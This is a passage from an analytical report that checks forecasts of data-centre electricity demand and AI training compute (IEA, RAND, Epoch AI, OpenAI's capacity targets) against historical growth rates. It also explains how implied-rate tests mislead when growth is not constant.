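|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 139 TWh | 50% | 465 TWh | 27% |
| Conventional | 346 TWh | about 7% | 485 TWh | 7% |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 17% | 950 TWh | 14.4% |

Conventional sites continue to grow as before, so the slowdown is entirely in AI-focused sites. If both groups kept growing at their 2025 rates, data centres would use about 1,540 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused sites using more than two-thirds. Total growth would average 26% a year and would speed up as the faster-growing group made up more of the total. Steady total growth of 14% or 15% therefore requires growth at AI-focused sites to slow.

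The slowdown could be gradual, with AI-focused growth falling evenly from 50% to 42% in 2026, then 34%, 27%, 21% and, in 2030, 14%. AI-focused sites would still add between 57 and 73 TWh in each of those five years, compared with about 46 TWh in 2025. The Base Case therefore assumes that the annual AI build-out gets somewhat larger and then stays about the same size.

The November projection makes little difference here. It projects that AI-focused sites will use an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, according to TRT Haber. Adding that to 139 TWh gives 489 TWh, which implies growth of 29% a year.

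The IEA expects a slowdown because of shortages of memory chips, advanced packaging and power equipment, long waits for grid connections, and the difficulty of financing so much construction. Spencer and Singh give enough figures to test two of these reasons.

Memory is the most immediate shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027. The shortage could last until at least the end of 2027, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start working.

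However, the Base Case needs only about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, less than existing memory production could support. If shipments grew steadily to that level, manufacturers would deliver about 75 GW from 2026 to 2030, compared with 125 GW at a constant 25 GW a year. Limited memory production explains why shipments can't keep doubling until 2027, but not why they should stay below the present limit for three years after that, when new factories will have opened.

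Past growth doesn't support such low shipments either. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian news report, suggests that the 18-fold increase since 2020 was in the stock of AI servers. That is 78% a year if the count ends in 2025 and 62% if it ends in 2026. The increase started from a small base, but a drop to 17% annual growth in shipments would still be abrupt.

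Finance is a stronger reason to doubt that this growth can last. Leading technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, to $715 billion, which would absorb almost all the cash their operations generate. They issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and spending can't rise 75% a year for long if they have to borrow the difference. Spencer and Singh also point out that share prices stopped rising across most of the industry after October 2025 as investors began to doubt the returns.

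The Base Case nevertheless seems to need very little growth in spending. It implies data-centre investment of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Asianet Newsable gives the 2025 total as $565 billion, so growth of about 11% a year would be enough. If worldwide investment rose 75% in 2026, as it did at the leading companies, it would reach about $990 billion and then have to fall to an average of $730 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Some of the companies' spending goes on things other than data centres, and memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so each dollar buys less equipment. Even so, the Base Case requires investment to level off almost at once.

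Satellite images offer a separate check on construction. The 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, out of an eventual 50 GW. This tenfold growth, more than 200% a year, is a poor reference rate for all AI-focused sites because the agency chose large sites that are under construction or expanding, most of which had little or no capacity two years earlier. The yearly addition of about 7.5 GW is more useful. At that pace, the remaining 33 GW would take more than four years.

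Growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres will almost certainly fall below 50% a year, since continuing at that rate would mean adding about 350 TWh in 2030 alone, seven or eight times the 2025 addition. The IEA's case for growth falling as far as 27% is less convincing. If growth averaged 35% instead and conventional sites followed the Base Case, all data centres would use about 1,110 TWh in 2030. Total use would have grown 18% a year, slightly faster than in 2025.

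### The high cases

RAND's figures are the highest in the table. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, attributes them to continued exponential growth in the supply of AI chips and puts AI demand at about 21 GW in 2025. From that level, demand would have to grow 80% a year to reach 68 GW in 2027, then 69% a year to reach 327 GW in 2030.

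The 2027 figure of 68 GW is less extreme than it looks, because the 21 GW starting point may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 need about 30 GW. The IEA's figures are consistent with that, since annual use of 139 to 155 TWh is an average draw of 16 to 18 GW, a little over half of 30 GW. Growing from 30 GW to 68 GW by 2027 takes 51% a year, almost exactly the rate at which AI-focused electricity use grew in 2025. It also means adding 19 GW a year, which is within the limit that memory production sets.

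To reach 327 GW in 2030, builders would have to add an average of 86 GW a year after 2027, about five times what they added for all kinds of data centres in 2025. If capacity grew by the same percentage each year, they would add 133 GW in 2030 alone, more than the combined capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. Components would have to become available far faster than anyone in the supply chain has planned for.

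At the average capacity factor of 49%, RAND's 327 GW would use about 1,400 TWh a year, three times the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites. But if AI capacity kept growing 50% a year from 30 GW, it would pass 327 GW before the end of 2031. RAND's figure depends on a growth rate observed for only a very short time, and small differences in that rate change the date when capacity reaches 327 GW by only a year or two.

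The growth rate implied by EPRI and Epoch AI's projection depends even more on the starting value. Growth from 5 to 50 GW in five years is 58% a year. If half of the 30 GW that AI chips needed in 2025 was in the United States, the starting value would be 15 GW, and reaching 50 GW would take growth of 27% a year. That is the same rate as in the IEA's Base Case for AI-focused sites worldwide, so the projection would look moderate rather than aggressive.

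The end point also has some support from Berkeley Lab. In Smith and colleagues' central projection, AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030, or 55% of US data-centre electricity. Adding cooling and other overheads at sites built for AI brings the average draw to about 46 GW. Smith and colleagues used shipment forecasts to reach a level close to EPRI and Epoch AI's, although both estimates assume that the chip boom continues.

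### A projection to 2050

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, gives a range of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh for data-centre electricity use in 2050. Reaching that range from 485 TWh in 2025 would require growth of 5.4% to 9.8% a year for 25 years. The historical record closest in length covers twenty years of capacity growth at just under 9% a year, so only the top of the range would be unprecedented.

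The low rates partly reflect the long horizon. If data centres reach the IEA's 950 TWh in 2030, their consumption would then need to grow only 3.2% a year to reach 1,800 TWh by 2050, or 8.7% a year to reach 5,000 TWh. At the Base Case's 14.4% a year, it would pass 1,800 TWh before the end of 2034 and 5,000 TWh in 2042. The IIASA range is compatible with rapid growth this decade as long as growth slows considerably afterwards, but a 25-year average can't show when that would happen.

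### Duplicate connection requests

Many electricity forecasts start from developers' requests for grid connections, which can count the same data centre several times. US utilities have received requests that exceed their peak demand or existing generating capacity. Business Recorder reports concerns that technology companies approach several utilities at once. A developer that wants one 1 GW site may ask three utilities for 1 GW each and build wherever it gets connected first. A national forecast that adds up these requests would include 3 GW for a single data centre.

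Duplicates inflate the ceiling but not the starting value, because data centres already in operation appear only once, so the error doesn't cancel out.

Smith and colleagues calculate that US data centres will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, up from about 44 GW in 2024. Suppose that developers will really build the extra 104 GW and that they request each site once, twice or three times.

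| Requests per site | Apparent capacity in 2030 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 GW | 22% |
| 2 | 252 GW | 34% |
| 3 | 356 GW | 42% |

The same construction looks like growth of 22%, 34% or 42% a year. The Texas queue alone holds more than 230 GW of requests from all large users, well above the 148 GW that Smith and colleagues calculate for data centres nationwide in 2030. London Economics International checked chip supply and similarly concluded that requests are inflated.

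A growing queue can also give a false reference rate. The size of a queue is the number of gigawatts developers intend to build multiplied by the average number of requests for each gigawatt. The queue grows as fast as real plans only if that average stays the same, but it probably rises, because longer waiting times give developers more reason to file extra requests. The Texas queue grew from 63 to 230 GW in thirteen months, a factor of 3.7. If the average number of requests per gigawatt doubled over that time, real plans grew by a factor of only 1.8.

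Even a genuine connection request overstates demand. Spencer and Singh note that data centres often request more capacity than they need at first and add servers gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average, and operators are trying to raise this share. If it reached 60% by 2030, supplying 649 TWh a year would require 123 GW of connections instead of 148 GW. Connection capacity would then grow 19% a year instead of 22% for the same electricity use.

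Plans for power stations have the same weakness. By August 2026, developers in the United States had proposed about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres, according to Portfolio. In April, the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants might supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also found from satellite images that work had begun on only about a fifth of the American on-site projects.

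Grid operators are now trying to remove speculative requests from their queues. Many ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, or connect whichever project is ready first. These changes should make the queues a better guide to future demand, but they also make new figures hard to compare with older ones. If a new rule halved the queue in Texas, the implied growth rate for that year would be −50%, even though builders might be connecting more data centres than ever.

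## Testing AI compute scenarios

AI compute has grown by a factor of 2.3 to 5 a year, depending on which part an analyst measures. A compute scenario that looks extreme beside an electricity forecast can therefore have slower growth than in recent years. The power it would need in its last few years is more often the problem than its growth rate.

### Measured growth rates

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Uncertainty |
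|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× (90% interval) |
| Compute stock, all chipmakers | since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× (90% interval) |
| Compute stock, Nvidia chips only | since 2019 | 2.3× | – |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2023 | about 6× | one exceptional year |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | since 2024 | 2.5× | may be slowing further |
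| Speed of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× (90% interval) |
| Power of the largest training runs | up to 2025 | 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× forecast to 2030 |
| Efficiency of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.34× | 1.26–1.40× for chips alone |

The growth rate for training compute comes from Epoch AI. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The interval for the growth rate runs from 4× to 6× a year, and growth at those two rates would lead to levels 7.6 times apart after five years. The estimate is also weakest for the latest period, because developers no longer disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

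Chip sales are easier to track. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 drove up demand for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July.

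The quarterly data behind these estimates confirm the sixfold rise. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 figures, Nvidia and Google chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 totaled about 91,000 H100-equivalents. Those sold in the last quarter of 2023 totaled 534,000, or 5.9 times as many.

The next quarter's figures show a problem with the 3.3× growth rate for the stock. The total rises to 925,000 H100-equivalents, 73% more than three months earlier, but 232,000 of these come from AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips, which the data did not previously include. The stock of Nvidia and Google chips grew by 30%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for all other chipmakers. A growth rate measured from 2022 therefore starts from a stock that is too small and counts the addition of chipmakers to the data as growth. The interval of 2.7× to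 4.1× in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) may not account for this. The effect on the latest totals is small because most of the stock is less than two years old.

The stock's growth rate was bound to fall once sales growth slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so chipmakers must have added about 13 million that year. If additions grow 2.5× a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, approaching 2.5×. Another item in Epoch AI's series, from November 2026, puts one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6×.

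Using 3.3× a year as the reference rate for a projection to 2030 would mean accepting 3.6 times as much compute as this path delivers. The longest record in the table is Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips, which starts in 2019 and shows growth of only 2.3× a year, although it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### Splitting compute growth into power, efficiency and time

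The energy identity explains why training compute has grown twice as fast as training power. With a run's energy split into power and duration, the yearly growth factors combine as follows:

compute growth = power growth × efficiency growth × duration growth

In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated all of these rates. Power has grown 2.2× a year, and the largest runs now draw more than 100 MW. Efficiency has improved by 40% a year for leading AI chips and by 26% for a wider set of chips. Runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year. Multiplying the low values together implies that training compute grows 3.5× a year, and multiplying the high values implies 4.6×. Measured growth is 4× to 5× a year. Shorter number formats could account for some of the difference.

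Pilz and colleagues also split the growth in leading supercomputers' speed into the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Each rose 1.6× a year, which together give the 2.5× growth in speed. Energy efficiency improved by only 1.34× a year, so power per chip must have risen about 19% a year (1.6 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.19). More than half of the gain in chip speed came from efficiency and the rest from higher power use. An analyst who treated all 1.6× as efficiency would underestimate future power needs by a factor of 2.4 over five years.

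Duration is the factor least likely to keep growing. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers want short cycles so that they can use new methods quickly. Epoch AI expects duration to grow by 10% to 20% a year until 2030. Suppose duration grows 1.15× a year and efficiency 1.4×. If developers still grow compute by 4.5× a year, power has to grow 2.8× a year. If power stays on its trend of 2.2× a year, compute growth slows to 3.5× a year.

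Both responses fall within Epoch AI's forecast that power will grow 2.2× to 2.9× a year and that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The researchers did not model whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and they consider the upper end especially doubtful.

### What 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 now requires

When Epoch AI judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP probably feasible by 2030, reaching that level took growth of 4× a year for six years. Grok 4 has since provided a later starting value:

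(2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶)^(1/5) = 400^(1/5) = 3.3

Training compute therefore has to grow 3.3× a year from 2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or 3.0× a year if the run finishes at the end of 2030, five and a half years after Grok 4's release. The required rate fell because Grok 4 used about 2.5 times as much compute as the path of 4× annual growth implied for 2025. Even at 4× a year, the low end of the measured range, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. At 5× a year, it would get there in spring 2029.

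Nobody outside the companies knows whether training compute is still on that path, because the developers of later models have not disclosed their size. If no run in 2026 exceeded Grok 4, compute would have to grow 4.5× a year for the remaining four years, which is in the middle of the historical range. If the largest run of 2026 was five times as large as Grok 4, the required rate would be 3.0× a year, well below that range.

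Data centres offer some indirect evidence. The run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, or 48 million for two months, the length that leading runs had reportedly settled at by 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The largest planned site it lists is Meta's Hyperion, which is due to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Reaching that from the May 2026 level would require growth of 2.7× a year, compared with 3.3× a year over the earlier period.

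At 3.3× annual growth from Hyperion's planned size, a site of 16 million H100-equivalents would open a year and a quarter after Hyperion. A site of 48 million would open in early 2030 at that rate, or in August 2030 at 2.7×, which leaves just enough time for a two-month run. These dates assume that Hyperion opens on schedule. But a run doesn't have to fit on one site, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

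Chip supply is less of a constraint. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will be about 860 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030, and even the two-month run would use less than 6% of it. A single run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, so the share used by a single run would have to double, which is easily achievable according to the 2024 study.

Construction time is a stronger objection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors unsure of their returns prefer to see how each product sells before paying for a larger one. A training run 400 times larger than Grok 4's requires 2.6 tenfold increases, which would add 2.6 years to the 3.7 years needed at 5× annual growth. This moves the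 date to late 2031 and reduces average growth to 2.6× a year. That is the most pessimistic reading, because lead times were probably already lengthening while training compute grew 5× a year, so the trend probably already includes part of the delay.

Reaching a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 requires slower growth than the historical rate, but leaves little room for delay. If power keeps growing 2.2× a year and efficiency 1.34× a year, while run duration stays constant, compute grows 2.9× a year and the largest run of 2030 reaches 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's 2025 report assumed that runs would stay short and reached nearly the same figure by a different method.

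### Extending the trend to 2035

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much computation a civilisation's energy supply could support, projects training compute nine years ahead from a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. In its "Current" scenario, compute grows 3.51× a year, a rate Sharma fitted to twelve well-known models released since 2012. The "Better" scenario uses 4.2× a year, an earlier published estimate for the deep-learning era, and the "Optimistic" scenario uses 10×, which Sharma presents as a stress test.

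The slowest rate depends on the method used to calculate it. Sharma's end points, about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012 and 3 × 10²⁶ in 2026, imply average growth of 4.7× a year. The fitted line is less steep because of the models in between, and Sharma warns that leaving out one of them, BERT-Large, would make it steeper. The starting value is also low, because Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Starting from Grok 4 would bring every level in the Current scenario forward by about 17 months. Using the fitted line and the lower starting value both make the scenario easier to achieve.

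To convert compute into energy, Sharma assumes that a training run in 2026 performs 10¹² operations per joule. This is reasonable. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed and using 1,700 watts with overheads performs about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Two generations of improvement at recent rates and a switch to 8-bit numbers would raise that to roughly 9 × 10¹¹. At 10¹² operations per joule, the 2026 run uses 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 83 GWh, which Sharma compares to four days of Estonia's electricity.

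The table extends that figure to 2035, once assuming no efficiency gain and once assuming the measured gain of 1.34× a year, which compounds to 14× over nine years.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Largest run in 2035 | Energy, constant efficiency | Energy, efficiency growing 1.34× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.51× | 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6,700 TWh | 480 TWh |
| Better | 4.2× | 1.2 × 10³² FLOP | 34,000 TWh | 2,400 TWh |
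| Optimistic | 10× | 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 83 million TWh | 6 million TWh |

The Optimistic scenario is impossible on these assumptions. One run would use about 35 times the world's total energy consumption in 2024, including oil, gas and coal. Sharma agrees that the scenario can't happen at fixed efficiency, and calculates that it would need an efficiency close to the Landauer limit.

Sharma considers the other two scenarios feasible, given "substantial but not unprecedented efficiency progress". If efficiency stays on trend, energy per run in the Current scenario would have to grow 2.6× a year (3.51 ÷ 1.34). A single run in 2035 would then use about 480 TWh, as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Over 100 days, that would be an average draw of 200 GW. The run would still use 330 TWh if chip efficiency grew 40% a year, and 840 TWh if it grew 26%.

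A comparison of growth rates alone would not have caught this. Energy is power times duration, and with power growing 2.2× a year and duration 1.26× to 1.5×, energy per run has recently grown 2.8× to 3.3× a year. The 2.6× that the scenario needs is slower. The scenario also looks modest for its first six years:

| Year | Energy of the largest run | Average draw over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.08 TWh | 0.03 GW |
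| 2030 | 3.9 TWh | 1.6 GW |
| 2032 | 27 TWh | 11 GW |
| 2035 | 480 TWh | 200 GW |

The 2030 run would fit in a data centre not much larger than today's biggest. Almost all the difficulty comes after 2032, when the same percentage growth applies to a run that already needs as much power as eleven large nuclear reactors produce.

Sharma avoids the 480 TWh by assigning less of the growth to energy and more to efficiency. Sharma assumes that energy per run grows between 100-fold and 1,000-fold by 2035. Compute in the Current scenario grows 81,000-fold, so efficiency has to improve 81- to 810-fold. That requires gains of 63% to 110% a year for nine years, compared with measured gains of 26% to 40% a year. The Better scenario requires 95% to 150% a year. AI hardware has never sustained such rates over a comparable period. Even the smallest required improvement, 81-fold, exceeds the 50-fold gain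 that one theoretical analysis found possible, although that analysis gave 50 as a minimum.

The paper's evidence for such progress is the change from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Rubin. Its table doesn't support this. It lists about 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule for Blackwell with 4-bit numbers and 2.5 × 10¹³ for Rubin, and Sharma notes that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per chip. The Blackwell figure may be too high, because the table shows a fivefold rise in Blackwell's efficiency from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, whereas halving the length of a number usually doubles a chip's speed. Two doublings from the 16-bit value would give 1.6 × 10¹³. Rubin would then be about 1.6 times as efficient after two years, a gain of 25% a year, which is close to the established trend and far below 63%. Sharma also expects gains from Rubin's faster memory and networking that peak speeds don't capture,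 but would need them to recur in every generation until 2035.

The paper's chart of computation per person splits the growth differently. Efficiency in the Current scenario improves only tenfold by 2035, or 29% a year, in line with past progress. The remaining growth comes from more chips and longer runs, so energy has to rise 8,100-fold, far above the paper's 1,000-fold limit, and one run would use 670 TWh. The other version reaches the same total compute with more realistic energy growth but less realistic efficiency gains.

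Sharma describes energy growth of 100 to 1,000 times as consistent with the IEA's projection that data centres' energy use will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. That is an increase by a factor of 2.3 in six years, or about 15% a year. At that rate, energy use would grow by a factor of 3.4 from 2026 to 2035, reaching nearly 1,900 TWh. Growth of 100 to 1,000 times over the same nine years would require an annual rate of 67% to 115%.

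The two figures are compatible only if a single training run takes a growing share of the total. A thousandfold increase brings the run to 83 TWh, or 4.4% of the extrapolated total, up from 0.015% in 2026, which data centres could accommodate. The 480 TWh implied by measured efficiency would be about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI reports that AI's power is currently split about equally between training, experiments and answering users' requests. If that stayed true, AI would use at least 1,450 TWh, even if no other company trained anything that year. This would leave about 430 TWh for all conventional computing, less than the IEA expects it to use in 2030.

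If energy use grows within Sharma's range and efficiency improves at the measured rate, compute could grow 2.2× to 2.9× a year until 2035. The largest run would then use between 4 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is at most a sixth of the compute in the Current scenario, but more than 800 times the compute used for Grok 4.

### OpenAI's 250 GW

Companies usually state their targets in power rather than compute. In an October Bloomberg column, *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, Denning (2025) cited reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees he wanted 250 GW of data-centre capacity by 2033, about a third of peak demand on the US grid. This figure is less firm than a published plan because it comes from reports of an internal remark.

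The starting value is better documented. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Growing from 1.9 to 250 GW in eight years requires capacity to grow 1.84× a year. It grew about 3.1× a year over those two years, so growth could slow considerably and OpenAI would still reach the target.

If OpenAI's capacity grew at a constant rate to 250 GW at the end of 2033, it would reach 136 GW at the end of 2032, and the company would add 114 GW in 2033. That equals the total capacity of the world's data centres in 2025 and is nearly seven times what builders added worldwide that year. Memory production can currently support about 25 GW of AI servers a year for all companies combined.

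OpenAI has since published a nearer target of 30 GW by 2030. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the company told investors about this target in April 2026 and said it had identified more than 8 GW of the capacity. A source told the newsletter that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from. Mujtaba's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030* reports that OpenAI also announced the goal publicly. The company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, for which Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration.

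| Period | Capacity at start and end | Growth factor per year | Average yearly addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 0.2 to 1.9 GW | 3.1× | 0.9 GW |
| 2025–2027 | 1.9 to 12 GW | 2.5× | 5 GW |
| 2027–2030 | 12 to 30 GW | 1.4× | 6 GW |
| 2030–2033 | 30 to 250 GW | 2.0× | 73 GW |

OpenAI's plan for 30 GW in 2030 doesn't formally replace its figure of 250 GW for 2033, but the two are hard to reconcile. If capacity grew at a constant rate to 250 GW, OpenAI would have 40 GW in 2030. Starting from 30 GW, it would have to double its capacity every year after three years of much slower growth, and build twelve times as much a year as before. The 30 GW target is much more plausible. It requires capacity to grow 1.7× a year from 2025, with additions of about 6 GW a year, roughly a third of the capacity added worldwide across all kinds of data centres in 2025.

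Counting contracted capacity as if it were running can make the long-range target look closer than it is. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the 10 GW is capacity under contract. Using it as the starting value for 2026 would lower the growth needed to reach 250 GW from 1.84× to 1.58× a year, even though most of the contracted data centres are not yet running.

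Denning's argument that 250 GW is infeasible depends partly on the historical window. In a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Denning looks back 15 years and concludes that nobody could build enough dispatchable generation, in practice gas-fired plants, in under a decade. That window just misses the boom of 2000 to 2010, when the United States rapidly expanded its gas-fired capacity. The longer record weakens the claim that such construction is impossible, but it does not make the target likely, since OpenAI alone would need at least as much new gas capacity in eight years as the whole United States added in that decade.

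## How the test misleads when growth is not constant

An implied growth rate is calculated as if a quantity grew by the same percentage every year, which few quantities do. Growth in AI compute and data-centre electricity use can slow as they approach a limit, speed up as their fastest-growing parts become a larger share of the total, or stall for two years and then jump.

### What the average proves

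Let r(t) be the logarithmic growth rate at time t. Its average over T years is

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt = ln(C/X₀) / T

The right-hand side is the implied logarithmic rate, however growth varies along the way. An average can't be higher than all of its values, so growth must at some point reach at least the implied rate. In annual data, the yearly growth factors multiply to C/X₀, so at least one year must likewise have growth of g or more.

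Failing the test is therefore informative, because a quantity that can't grow as fast as the implied rate can't reach the ceiling in time, however its growth varies from year to year. Passing shows much less, because the implied rate is an average and doesn't limit growth in the fastest year. The IEA's projection of 950 TWh in 2030 implies growth of 14.4% a year from 2025. If data centres' electricity use grew by only 8% a year until 2028, it would have to grow by 24.7% in both 2029 and 2030, far faster than the 17% of 2025.

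The analyst can also calculate how much delay would rule out a projection. If growth could never exceed 17% a year, a single year of growth below 4.5% would make it impossible to reach 950 TWh by 2030.

In a ten-year projection, at least one five-year half must grow at the ten-year average rate or faster. If that average is above the highest five-year rate on record, at least one half must exceed the record too. A ten-year rate that matches past ten-year windows can still contain a half that grows faster than any five years on record. The remedy is to calculate a rate for each year or sub-period that the scenario reports and compare it with past windows of the same length.

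### Slowing growth

A quantity that slows towards a limit starts out much faster than its average. On a logistic curve with limit K and steepness b, the logarithmic growth rate is

r = b(1 − X/K)

This is 0.9b when the quantity stands at 10% of its limit and 0.1b at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the quantity by nine and takes ln(81)/b years, so the average rate is

ln(9) ÷ (ln(81)/b) = b/2

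because ln(81) is twice ln(9). Initial growth is therefore 0.9b ÷ 0.5b, or 1.8 times the average, and final growth is a fifth of the average.

Suppose the rise from 10% to 90% takes ten years. The implied growth rate is 24.6% a year, but the quantity grows 47% in the first year, 28% in the fifth and 5.5% in the tenth. Growth averages 38% a year over the first five years. If similar quantities had grown by at most 30% a year over five years, an analyst who compared that record with the implied rate would wrongly conclude that this curve stays within it.

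Yearly additions instead start at 4.7% of the limit, peak at 10.8% in the fifth and sixth years and fall back to 4.7%. An analyst should therefore check percentage growth in the first years, when it is hardest to achieve, and additions in the middle years, when factories and builders have the most to deliver.

In the IEA's long-range projections, growth speeds up before it slows down. In the Base Case of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres use 415 TWh in 2024, 945 TWh in 2030 and around 1,200 TWh in 2035. Growth averages 14.7% a year until 2030, up from a historical rate of about 12% since 2017, and 4.9% a year afterwards. Yearly additions average 88 TWh until 2030 and 51 TWh afterwards. Testing only the 2035 figure would show a slowdown and miss the earlier acceleration, because growth over the full eleven years averages 10.1% a year, below the historical rate.

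Two of the IEA's other cases have the same pattern. The table combines their 2030 levels with the agency's 2035 figures, which are about 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case and 700 TWh in the Headwinds Case.

| Case (2025 edition) | Average growth, 2024–2035 | 2024–2030 | 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 13.7% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Base | 10.1% | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Headwinds | 4.9% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

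Averaged to 2035, the Lift-Off Case looks only slightly faster than the past, although it needs growth of 20% a year for six years.

The slowdown after 2030 rests on weaker evidence than the growth before it. The IEA's model starts from industry projections of server shipments, which Spencer and Singh say extend only five years ahead. Their 2026 update raises data-centre emissions in 2035 to around 350 million tonnes, from 300 million in the 2025 edition. If emissions per unit of electricity were the same in both editions, consumption in 2035 would be about 1,400 TWh, which implies growth of 8% a year after 2030. Greater use of gas could also explain the higher emissions, so the revision is only weak evidence that the agency now expects a smaller slowdown.

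### S-curves with an unknown limit

The limit is usually the least certain part of an S-curve. In their hydrogen study, Odenweller and colleagues simulated many paths instead of picking one, and calculated how likely each level of capacity was in each year.

The table applies a small version of this to data centres. It starts from 485 TWh in 2025 and combines three initial growth rates with three invented limits. The first rate is the IEA's average for the five years to 2024, the second is its figure for 2025, and the third is close to Berkeley Lab's projection for the United States.

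| Initial growth | Limit 1,000 TWh | Limit 2,000 TWh | Limit 5,000 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 740 in 2030, 890 in 2035 | 810 in 2030, 1,180 in 2035 | 840 in 2030, 1,370 in 2035 |
| 17% | 810 in 2030, 950 in 2035 | 950 in 2030, 1,440 in 2035 | 1,020 in 2030, 1,900 in 2035 |
| 22% | 870 in 2030, 980 in 2035 | 1,090 in 2030, 1,630 in 2035 | 1,220 in 2030, 2,470 in 2035 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, data centres have about a 44% chance of using roughly 950 TWh or more in 2030, and a 56% chance of passing 1,200 TWh by 2035. The limit affects use far more in 2035 than in 2030. With initial growth of 17%, raising the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 TWh increases use by a quarter in 2030 but doubles it in 2035.

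The equal weights are arbitrary, and a serious study would need evidence for them. The growth rate also falls from the first year in every curve in the table, because the curves are logistic. The method works well when growth is approaching an uncertain limit, but it would miss an acceleration.

### Mixed growth

A total's growth rate can rise even if the growth rate of each part stays constant. If a fifth of a total grows 50% a year and the rest grows 8%, the total grows 16.4% in the first year and faster each year after that, because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it.

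| Year | Fast part | Slow part | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 86 | 116 | 16% |
| 2 | 45 | 93 | 138 | 19% |
| 3 | 68 | 101 | 168 | 22% |
| 4 | 101 | 109 | 210 | 25% |
| 5 | 152 | 118 | 269 | 28% |

Extending the first year's growth of 16.4% over five years would give a total of 214, which is a fifth too low. An analyst who compared that first-year rate with the five-year average of 21.9% might think the projection assumes an unexplained acceleration.

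The total's logarithmic growth rate is an average of the two parts' rates, r_A and r_B, weighted by their shares. As the faster part's share s rises, the total's rate increases each year by

s(1 − s)(r_A − r_B)²

This expression is never negative, so a total's growth can't slow down if all its parts grow at constant rates. The expression is largest when the two parts are the same size. At that point in the example, the total's logarithmic growth rate rises by 2.7 percentage points a year.

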